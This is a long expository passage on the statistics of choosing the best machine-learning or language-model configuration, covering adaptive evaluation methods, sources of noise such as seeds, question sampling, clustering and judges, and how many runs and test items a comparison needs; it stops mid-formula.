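With language models, an evaluation is often one model's answer to one test question. The models are already trained, but evaluating them can still be expensive. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000.

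The PULSE method builds on UCB-E, an earlier bandit algorithm. At each step, UCB-E evaluates the model whose average score plus √(a/Nᵢ) is highest, where Nᵢ is the number of questions model i has answered and a controls how much the algorithm explores. Models with high averages or few answers therefore go first. PULSE also uses a small statistical model to estimate the probability that a language model will correctly answer a question it has not yet been asked. These estimates are possible because models that succeed on the same questions tend to resemble each other.

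Such predictions may be systematically wrong, so PULSE corrects them. Suppose a model has answered 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. PULSE adds up the model's 100 known scores and 900 predicted scores, then draws one of the 900 unanswered questions at random and has the model answer it. It subtracts the predicted score on that question from the real one, multiplies the difference by 900, and adds the result to the total. Averaged over the possible draws, this correction cancels the total prediction error, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Good predictions make the corrections small and the estimate precise. PULSE also gives the predictions less weight when they have been unreliable.

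Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded answers to two sets of 12,000 and 9,500 questions, with 500 repetitions. They varied the gap between the top two models from 1 to 3 percentage points. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than using no predictions. As with half-trained models, a biased score that takes little compute can be worse than a noisy but unbiased one.

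PULSE has a finite-sample guarantee, a lower bound on the probability of identifying the best model. The bound holds only if the parameter *a* is below a limit that depends on the unknown gaps. It also gives no useful assurance at the scale of these experiments, because for 1,000 models, half a million calls and a gap of 2 percentage points between the top two models, it is below zero even if the predictions are perfect. The practical case for PULSE therefore rests on the measured saving. "Best" here means best on the questions of that benchmark, and the model may not keep its lead on new questions.

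Sometimes the models' answers are cheap but the correct answers are expensive, because an expert has to write them. For this case, *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes Select-LLM, a method that selects questions instead of models. It compares all the models' answers and asks the expert about the question on which the answers of the leading candidates for best model differ most, since a question they all answer alike cannot help separate them. Across 23 datasets, with 1,000 random draws of questions from each, Select-LLM found the best model with up to 81.8% fewer expert answers than the strongest alternative. These results come from simulations on existing benchmarks and don't give the probability of choosing the wrong model on a new one.

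In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) use human judgements to rank translation systems, and want the whole ranking to be accurate but care most about the top. Suppose model i has weight ωᵢ and receives Nᵢ judgements, and the noise variance σ² is the same for every model. The weighted sum of the variances of the estimated scores, Σ ωᵢσ²/Nᵢ, is then smallest when Nᵢ is proportional to √ωᵢ. They set each weight to 1/rank², so they choose each model with probability proportional to 1 over its current rank. With 15 models, the current leader gets about 30% of the judgements and the last model 2%.

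Unlike OCBA, this rule ignores the gaps and keeps giving many evaluations to a leader that is far ahead. It still did well on recorded judgements from 37 translation contests. Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement with the full ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect, again with most weight on the top. The rule's agreement averaged 0.951 over contests and budgets, compared with 0.924 for equal sampling. A method that could look up the true ranking before choosing each judgement also scored 0.951. The organisers of the 2026 contest have since used adaptive sampling for their live evaluation.

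The order of the test items mattered more than the choice of sampling rule. When judges saw the easiest items first, agreement fell to 0.849 for the rank-based rule and 0.873 for equal sampling, because models with few judgements had faced only easy items. Estimating each item's difficulty and adjusting for it raised the rank-based rule's agreement to 0.903. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the ranking converges to the true one if every model keeps some minimum chance of selection, and that their weighting is optimal under equal, independent normal noise. Neither result gives an error probability for a finite number of judgements.

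Budgets that count evaluations also treat a call to a small model as equal to a call to a large one. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) accounts for the price of each call. Its method, GittinsEval, gives every configuration an index, which is the guaranteed score at which the developer would be indifferent between accepting that score and paying to test the configuration further. The index is higher for configurations that look good, are still uncertain or are cheap to test. GittinsEval next tests the configuration with the highest index. If the developer has to stop early, it recommends the configuration with the highest posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation, to reduce the risk of choosing one that only scored well early by luck.

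Xie and colleagues tested the index rule on recorded answers, including 57 school and professional subjects with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt in each. The average loss from picking an inferior configuration, which the EOC measures, was often close to zero after 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation. They prove that the rule gives the best trade-off between score and cost under a normal model, provided the developer fully tests any configuration before choosing it. They state that this does not guarantee finding the best configuration on a real benchmark. The measured results may also be somewhat optimistic, because they used the same benchmarks to choose the setting that weighs cost against quality. The stronger of their two versions also took its prior from the benchmarks' average scores, which a developer would have to estimate from related tasks.

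## What counts as an independent replication

Selection procedures treat each new score as an independent draw, and their guarantees apply to the average score over infinitely many draws. That average depends on what the developer redraws. If she retrains two configurations with new seeds but always tests them on the same 500 questions, a 95% guarantee covers their average scores on those questions, but not on other questions of the same kind.

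### What a developer can redraw

Each row of the table assumes that everything else stays the same.

| What the developer redraws | What the average settles on | What she can claim about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | The recipe's mean score with this training set and this test set | The recipe is better on this benchmark when trained on these data |
| Division into training and test data | The recipe's mean score over divisions of this dataset | The recipe is better on this dataset, however she divides it |
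| Test items | One trained model's mean score over all items of this kind | This trained model is better on such items |
| Sampled answers | One trained model's mean score on these questions | This trained model is better on these questions |
| Judge or prompt wording | The mean over comparable judges or prompts | The result does not depend on one judge or one wording |

To claim that a recipe is better on new questions, the developer has to redraw both the training seed and the questions. Moss and colleagues redrew seeds and data divisions together, but they took all their divisions from one dataset, so their averages describe only that dataset. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, applies the same reasoning to prompts. Agreement among repeated runs of one model with one prompt supports conclusions about that model and prompt only.

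A single seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order. Some developers vary only one of these. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions about which matters more. In one study, changing a single bit of the initial weights altered a network's predictions as much as changing every source of randomness. Jordan reproduced this result, although it depended on the length of training.

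### Scores that share a dataset

Statisticians call a series of scores exchangeable if reordering them makes no difference to their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are scores that share an unknown error. Suppose a developer trains one configuration several times and tests every run on the same questions. The score of run r is then

Yᵣ = μ + b + εᵣ.

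Here μ is the configuration's mean score over all questions of that kind, b is how much easier or harder these particular questions are for it, and εᵣ is the noise in run r. The scores are exchangeable because the order of the runs doesn't matter, but they are not independent because they share the same b, so an easy set of questions raises them all.

For a fixed set of questions, b is constant and only the noise varies between runs. The scores are therefore independent given the dataset, but their average converges to μ + b instead of μ. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal b, because adding 2 points to every score leaves the spread unchanged. Rinott's procedure and KN both use that spread to set their sample sizes, so neither can account for b.

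When two configurations answer the same questions, any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out when we compare their scores. The remaining error comes from questions that suit one configuration better than the other.

### The limit on what reruns can achieve

Suppose the developer tests A and B on the same M items, drawn at random from a large population, and runs each configuration R times. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of a configuration's score on those items from run to run. Let τ be the standard deviation, from item to item, of the difference between A's and B's expected scores over reruns.

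The observed lead is the average of the M expected differences plus the average noise of A's runs minus that of B's. The average over items has variance τ²/M. Each configuration's run noise has variance σ_run²/R, and the noise has a mean of zero whatever the items are. If A's runs are independent of B's, the variances add:

Var(observed lead) = 2σ_run²/R + τ²/M.

More runs reduce only 2σ_run²/R. The other part, τ²/M, is a floor that no number of reruns can lower.

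The table compares the full calculation with one that ignores the choice of questions, using σ_run = 1 point, M = 500 and τ = 0.316 on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. This value of τ would arise if A always succeeded and B always failed on 5.5% of questions, the reverse held on 4.5%, and the two had equal expected scores on the rest. A's true lead would then be 1 point.

| Runs of each | Standard error, runs only | Chance of picking B, runs only | Standard error, runs and questions | Chance of picking B, runs and questions |
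|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 1.63 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 4% | 1.53 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.14 | practically 0 | 1.42 | 24% |
| Endless | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 24% |

With δ = 1 and α = 0.05, Bechhofer's formula requires six runs of each configuration. The developer would report a PCS of 95%, but she has only a 74% chance of picking the better configuration for questions of this kind. Another 94 runs of each would raise this to 76%. B is the worse configuration for such questions, but it has the higher expected score on about 24% of possible sets of 500 questions, and on those sets more reruns make her more certain that B is better.

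Bechhofer's theorem still holds in this example, because the true mean here is the expected score on the 500 questions. Sometimes that is the mean that matters, as in the example Wang (2025) gives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* of a driving test with public questions, where a candidate only has to master those questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the given questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy". Comparing 22 language models, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

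### Noise from training

Differences in accuracy between training runs may come mostly from the limited size of the test set. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 64 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

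The reason is that each fully trained network made nearly independent errors from image to image. Suppose a fraction eᵢ of runs misclassify image i. If the errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

(1/M²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ),

which predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan measured. On an unlimited supply of such images, he estimated that the variance between runs would be about 20 times smaller, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

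Jordan suggests that one run per configuration is enough when runs have the same underlying quality. That is reasonable for a developer who needs one good network, but comparing configurations on the same 10,000 images with one run each still leaves a standard error of about 0.2 points from run noise, in addition to the uncertainty from the choice of images. The assumption of equal quality also doesn't always hold. Seeds produced real differences in quality when training was short, when fine-tuning of the language model BERT-large was unstable, and when the test data were unlike the training data.

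*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) examines such a change in data. It compares two rules for choosing hyperparameters when the final model has to work in an unfamiliar setting, such as wildlife photographs from a new camera location. The standard rule picks the configuration with the best validation score on the familiar settings combined. The alternative takes the 16 of 64 configurations with the best such scores, then picks the one that does best and most consistently when each familiar setting in turn is left out of training.

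Zaveri trained the selected configurations with five seeds each. The median standard deviation between seeds was 2.25 points on TerraIncognita, a wildlife benchmark, and 1.17 points on SVIRO, a benchmark of car interiors. If seed effects were independent across configurations, the difference between two configurations' five-seed averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points on TerraIncognita and 0.7 on SVIRO.

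The difference between the alternative rule and the standard rule changed sign across the five seeds in 11 of 14 settings. For a variant of the alternative rule, the sign changed in 10 of the 12 settings where it and the standard rule chose different configurations. A developer with one seed could therefore have found either rule better in most settings. If two configurations performed equally well, the sign would change across five seeds in 15 out of 16 cases, so these results are only slightly more consistent than chance.

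The alternative rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 points in one car model, so more seeds would not have settled whether it helps in new settings. Zaveri therefore treated the 14 settings as the replications and did not count the five seeds in each setting as 70 independent observations. The rule's average advantage, weighting the two benchmarks equally, was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0.

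### Noise in language-model evaluations

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. Wang calls the resulting variation prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. For the difference between two models on the same questions, the two variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance between questions of the expected difference + average variance within a question.

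Wang measured prediction noise (from sampling answers) and data noise (from the choice of questions) for many pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger, because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so averaging many answers per question can reduce the total standard error by more than half. Reruns help less in the example with A and B, where the two sources contribute equally with one run of each.

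These proportions depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A developer who lowers the temperature may see her reruns agree more closely without learning any more about which model is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a hypothetical true-or-false test on which setting the temperature to zero eliminates the variation between answers but triples the variance between questions.

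Repeated answers from one trained model also give no information about other training runs of the same recipe. Wang's estimates of prediction noise rely on the model drawing each answer independently, whereas a training seed affects all of a model's answers together. Wang compared models that differed only in training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark, and fewer on another. A significant difference between two trained models can therefore be real without showing that one recipe is better.

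If another language model grades the answers, its standards are a further source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges assess 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Variation between repeated assessments of the same response by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%.

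With one judge, adding responses narrows the confidence interval around that judge's average score rather than around the true value. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. Using three judges and three prompt wordings reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the baseline cost. The largest design, with three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times the baseline and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

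These percentages describe the error in an average score, not in a comparison of two scores. A judge equally strict with A and B shifts both scores without changing their difference, but if the judge prefers A's writing style, the difference changes, and the developer needs other judges to detect this. The alternative wordings and judges also have to measure the same thing. Messing requires different prompts to keep the same task, scoring rubric and answer format, since otherwise their average has no clear meaning.

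The proportions differ when answers are scored with an answer key instead of a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls mainly for new questions.

Other choices in an evaluation can matter far more than either result suggests. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, list four scores for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions: 65.2%, 59.1%, 55.7% and 40.2%. The 25-point gap between the highest and lowest almost certainly reflects different prompts, sampling settings or methods of extracting the answers, so one evaluator could not have discovered it by rerunning the same setup, however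 many times. The paper attributes such discrepancies to random answers and small benchmarks, but all four evaluators used the same benchmark, and one pass through its 198 questions has a standard error of at most 3.6 points.

### Questions that come in clusters

The τ²/M term in the variance formula assumes that the items are drawn independently. But many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

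If every cluster has m questions and any two questions in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent questions. Suppose the 500 questions in the example with A and B come from 100 passages with five questions each, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3 within a passage. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, and even with unlimited reruns, the chance of picking the worse configuration is 32% instead of 24%.

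Real clusters vary in size and correlation, so Miller's method works directly from the observed differences. For each question, it subtracts the overall average difference from the difference between A's and B's scores. It then adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the number of questions gives the standard error. Deviations in the same direction accumulate before squaring, so a cluster in which one model does unusually well on every question adds a lot to the standard error.

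Miller compared standard errors for single models with and without a correction for clustering. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision, calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Corrected ÷ uncorrected standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
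| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The correction for a difference between two models may be smaller, because many of the same passages are hard for both models.

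*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates a single variance for the effect of belonging to a cluster. This method treats the questions within a cluster as exchangeable, with the same correlation between every pair. That assumption is only approximate if some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, but Miller's formula still estimates the right variance in that case.

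Rewording a question creates a cluster too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases to estimate uncertainty. Repeated answers to one question need the same treatment. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If a developer collected 20 answers to each question and treated them all as independent, her standard error would be about 2.7 times too small.

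### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation produces several test scores from one dataset. In the ten-fold version, the developer divides the data into ten parts, or folds. She trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. The ten scores are not independent replications, because any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and each test fold is part of the training data for the other nine runs. If the dataset happens to favour A, the scores in every fold tend to favour A.

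For a simplified calculation, suppose the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of σ_d in each fold and a correlation of ρ between any two folds. The average over K folds then has variance

σ_d²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K,

whereas the usual formula, which divides the sample variance by K, gives σ_d²(1 − ρ)/K on average. The estimate is too small for two reasons. It ignores the correlation between folds, and the folds also differ less from each other than independent scores would.

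With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the true standard error is about 1.5 times the usual estimate. If the developer repeats the procedure ten times, reshuffling the data each time, and any two of the 100 scores still have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 3.5 times the estimate. The true standard error falls only from 0.44σ_d to 0.33σ_d, and more reshuffles cannot bring it below 0.32σ_d, although the estimate approaches zero. KN would treat each reshuffle as new evidence and stop too early for any claim beyond that dataset. Estimating ρ from the scores does not solve this, because an effect common to all the folds does not show up in the differences between them.

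Zaveri's 14 settings have a similar problem because he tested each one by training on the others in the same benchmark, so the tests shared most of their training data. He warns that his interval does not precisely describe a wider population of datasets. Leaving data out also changes the true mean slightly, because ten-fold cross-validation estimates the performance of a recipe trained on 90% of the data.

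### Input uncertainty in simulation

Simulation researchers call the same problem "input uncertainty". To simulate a queue, an analyst needs a probability distribution for the service times, which she usually estimates from a limited number of real customers. Running more simulations helps her identify more reliably which design is best under the estimated distribution, but it cannot correct errors in that distribution, just as rerunning a model cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of test questions.

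More data may be impossible to collect. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, mention that General Motors has compared ranges of vehicle features using a simulation based on a one-time consumer survey. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) studies the common case in which all the designs share one estimated input distribution. An error in that distribution can cancel in comparisons if it affects the designs equally, but it can also change which design is best.

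Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, propose choosing the design that is most likely to be the best, given the uncertainty about the input. Suppose the data leave B possible input models, θ₁ to θ_B, with probabilities p₁ to p_B. The most probable best is the design i that maximises

Σ_b p_b × 1{design i has the highest true mean under θ_b},

where the indicator 1{…} equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. Finding it takes two levels of selection. The analyst identifies the best design under each input model, then adds up the probabilities of the models under which each design wins.

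Suppose a developer is unsure what mix of requests her users will send. She considers three mixes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and knows how each configuration would score on each mix.

| Configuration | Mix 1 (0.5) | Mix 2 (0.3) | Mix 3 (0.2) | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 74 | 78 | 78.3 | 74 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79.5 | 79 |
| C | 76 | 80 | 75 | 77.0 | 75 |

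A is the most probable best because it wins under the mix that has probability 0.5. B is one point behind A under that mix and has the highest average over the three mixes. Like the PCS, the most probable best depends on how often a choice is right, not on how far a wrong choice falls short. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) instead selects the design with the best result under its least favourable input model, which is again B.

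The probabilities are useful even to a developer who prefers another criterion. Kim and colleagues point out that if one design has a probability close to one of being the best, uncertainty about the input hardly affects the choice. If several designs have similar probabilities, more real data may be worth collecting. In the example, A has only an even chance of being the best, and more testing on the three mixes would not change that.

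When no more data are available, Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues report a set of designs instead of a single pick. Their method reweights the observed input data within limits set by the sample size. A design stays in the set if, for each rival, some permitted weighting makes the design better than that rival. All three configurations in the table would remain if the three mixes were the permitted weightings. In the limit of large samples, the set contains the true best design with at least the chosen probability, provided the number of simulations grows faster than the amount of input data.

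An analyst who can collect more input data must divide her budget between collecting it and running simulations. Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, prove that under their assumptions the most probable best converges to the true best as the input data grow. The remaining probability that another design is better shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how easily the data can distinguish the true input model from the most similar one under which a different design would be best. If a small change in users' requests would make B better than A, the developer needs many observations of real requests, even if she has measured both configurations precisely on the requests she already has.

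## How many runs and test items a comparison needs

Once a developer has decided what to redraw, she can calculate how many runs and test items she needs. She has to calculate the two numbers separately because adding runs and adding test items reduce different parts of the noise.

### Training runs

The number of runs in Bechhofer's formula depends on (σ/δ)², so estimating that number starts with σ. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds for this stage of training, in which developers improve an existing language model by rewarding its good outputs. At that noise level, Verma calculates that a comparison of two recipes needs about 16 seeds of each to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

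These figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the recipes are identical, the test reports a difference 5% of the time, and if the gain is real and of the stated size, the test detects it 80% of the time. The formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the gain. It has the same form as Bechhofer's, with 2.80 in place of h. A developer who only has to choose between the two recipes, with a PCS of 95%, needs 6, 16 or 34 runs of each. The test costs almost three times as much because it must also limit false claims when there is no difference.

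Choosing among ten recipes raises h to 2.42. With δ = 2 points, the developer needs 74 runs of each recipe, or 740 in total. If each run occupies a machine for a day, the 740 runs take about two years of machine time. With δ = 5 points, she needs 120 runs in total.

Other kinds of training are much less noisy. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three small image classifiers on three datasets, 50 times each, and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) evaluates agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) repeatedly without retraining them. It recommends 9 evaluations of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect 1 point, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a much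 larger standard deviation of 4.4 points when they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The table shows how many runs are needed to detect a 2-point difference at these noise levels.

| Setting | σ (points) | Choosing between two: runs each | Choosing among ten: total runs | Testing two: runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers, noisiest case | 0.69 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
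| Repeated evaluations of an agent | 1.5 | 4 | 70 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning for Greek | 4.4 | 27 | 570 | 76 |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | 5 | 34 | 740 | 99 |

All these counts are based on a known σ. A developer who has to estimate it needs more runs, especially in the first row, where one or two runs would give almost no information about the noise.

She also has to use the right σ, which Verma stresses is the spread between independent runs, not between checkpoints of one run.

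Even an estimate of the right σ can be very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They then calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds of each recipe. But their 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The scores also look more like two normal runs and one failure than like ordinary variation, and a single standard deviation describes that pattern poorly.

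The control was still worth running. The 7.7-point range between seeds was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They did establish one accuracy effect, of 6.9 points, by comparing 15 separately trained models, some with a certain stage in their recipe and some without. Runs of different recipes that share a feature can therefore serve as replications when the question is about that feature.

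Published gains are often too small to detect reliably with the number of runs used. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins that nine papers reported for methods of automatically improving agents. The median was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 5 independent runs of each method on the benchmark SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench v2.1. A gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, would take 33 and 181 runs.

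A developer can also try to reduce σ. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the seed-to-seed standard deviation by about two-thirds, which reduced the requirement from 56 seeds to 6 or 7. However, Verma retracted an earlier finding that the two versions performed equally well, because it came from a single seed. The 4-bit version is also a different configuration, so the recipe that works best for it may not work best for the 16-bit version.

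### Test items

When each item is marked pass or fail, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 79%, σ is about 0.41.

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks on which two models both score near 79%, and suppose for now that each model gets its own random set of 500. Solving Bechhofer's formula for δ gives

δ = hσ√(2/n) = 1.645 × 0.407 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.042.

The benchmark can therefore separate the two models with a PCS of 95% only if their true pass rates differ by at least 4.2 points. With ten models, the difference must be at least 6.2 points. To separate two models that are 1 point apart, the developer would need about 9,000 tasks for each.

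Sobel and Huyett tabulated sample sizes for pass/fail data in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957). The experimenter tests the same number of units from each process and picks the one with the most successes. The tables cover 2, 3, 4 and 10 processes and gaps from 5 to 50 points. In Goldsman's example with four treatments, a gap of 10 points and a PCS of 95%, each treatment needs 212 observations.

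That number has to be large enough for any success rates, so it allows for the noisiest case, when they are close to 50%. If the developer knew that all four rates were near 79%, a normal approximation would give about 141. Sobel and Huyett offered an alternative specification for experimenters with such prior knowledge.

Bechhofer and Kulkarni later found that the experimenter can save observations without lowering the PCS by stopping as soon as the runner-up can at best tie. In Goldsman's illustration, the leader has 130 successes after 180 of the 212 observations and the runner-up has 97. The runner-up is 33 behind with 32 observations left, so the experimenter can stop.

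### Testing models on the same items

Models on a benchmark normally face the same tasks, and this makes the comparison much more precise. Score each task as +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they both pass or both fail. The average of these scores is A's lead. If the models disagree on a fraction d of tasks and the true gap is Δ, the variance of one score is d − Δ², which is almost equal to d when the gap is small. The smallest gap that n tasks can separate is then about

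δ = h√(d/n).

If two models' errors were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 33% of tasks, and the formula would again give 4.2 points. Models of similar ability usually disagree less. If they disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, a gap of 2.3 points is enough to separate them.

| Comparison | Gap that 500 tasks can separate | Tasks needed for a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, separate tasks | 4.2 points | 9,000 |
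| Two models, same tasks, 10% disagreement | 2.3 points | 2,700 |
| Two models, same tasks, 5% disagreement | 1.6 points | 1,350 |
| Ten models, separate tasks | 6.2 points | 19,400 |
| Ten models, same tasks, 10% disagreement between any two | 3.4 points | 5,800 |

All the rows assume independent tasks from the population that the developer cares about, so reruns of the same 500 do not count.

How often two configurations differ in whether they answer correctly can matter more than the size of the gain. In the long-video question-answering comparisons in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), giving the model extra evidence changed whether it was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. Choosing the video frames differently changed more of the results. A 3.0-point gain from adding evidence was therefore stronger support for a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from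 changing frame selection on the same number of questions.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to how many items a benchmark needs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that compressing a model changes its accuracy by less than 2 points. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions (749 versus 2,164), because compression changed fewer of its results (4.8% versus about 14%).

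Low disagreement does not help much if there are few items. The five best systems on *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark with 322 test items, disagree with each other on 3.6% of items on average. At a significance level of 1% and 80% power, the smallest detectable gap is also 3.6 points, while the largest gap among the five is 2.8. For a gap of that size to be detectable, one system would have to win all of the dozen or so items on which the two disagreed. A developer who only has to choose between two of these systems could do so with a 95% probability of correct selection (PCS) if the gap between them were about 1.7 points.

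Averaging several answers to each task removes the part of the disagreement that comes from sampling. Wang finds that combining this with pairing on questions can make differences several times smaller detectable. If half of the 10% disagreement came from sampled answers, perfect averaging would halve the number of tasks needed to detect a 1-point gap, to 1,350, but would require many more calls per task.

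The developer can also test the models on one task at a time and stop when the lead is large enough. Goldsman describes a 1968 procedure by Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel that states the smallest important difference as a ratio of odds, θ, where a model's odds are its pass rate divided by its failure rate. With two models, the procedure stops when one has passed L more tasks than the other and

(1/θ)^L ≤ α/(1 − α).

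Pass rates of 80% and 79% give θ ≈ 1.063, so the developer needs a lead of 48 tasks. She would reach it after about 4,300 tasks on average, less than half the 9,000 in the fixed design.

That procedure assumes that the two models' results are independent. On shared tasks, the same argument works if θ is the ratio of tasks that only A passes to tasks that only B passes. If the models disagree on 10% of tasks and A leads by 1 point, only A passes 5.5% of tasks and only B passes 4.5%. A lead of 15 is then enough, and reaching it takes about 1,400 tasks on average. Together, pairing and early stopping cut the original 9,000 tasks by more than 80%.

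### Sharing seeds

Pairing runs by seed can help in the same way. If two configurations have the same noise variance σ² and their scores on shared seeds have correlation ρ, the variance of one difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ², so the comparison needs 1 − ρ times as many runs as it would without pairing.

Giving both systems the same random inputs can greatly reduce the number of simulation runs a comparison needs. Goldsman compared a single queue for two servers with a separate queue for each, using 20 runs of each system. With independent random numbers, the confidence interval for the difference was ±9.26. When both systems received the same customers with the same service times, it was ±3.37. Independent simulations would need about 7.5 times as many runs to produce an interval that narrow.

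Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found similar gains in a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy. Across 22 shared seeds, results with and without a universal basic income had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, a paired comparison needs a tenth as many runs as an independent one for the same precision. Sharma's tentative explanation is that the seed largely determines which of a few fiscal regimes the government settles into, and that adding a basic income seldom changes the regime.

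Two neural networks trained with the same seed may have no such common cause. If their architectures differ, they cannot start from the same weights, and they may use up random numbers at different rates and so see the training data in different orders. Even very similar recipes may diverge, as Jordan's networks did after a change of one bit in the initial weights. The developer should therefore measure the correlation ρ before counting on pairing to require fewer runs. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than using independent seeds.

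When the correlation ρ is zero, pairing widens an interval from a few runs, because a paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Sharma treats pairing as harmless in that case, which is true only of the variance. With three runs of each configuration, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 for paired differences and 2.78 for independent runs, so pairing narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.6.

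### Adjusting for early training statistics

Another idea is to explain some of the noise with data that the developer already has. If a run had an unusually high validation loss early in training, its final accuracy may be low for the same reason. Huang tested this on all 450 image-classifier runs by calculating

adjusted score = Y − θ(X − average X),

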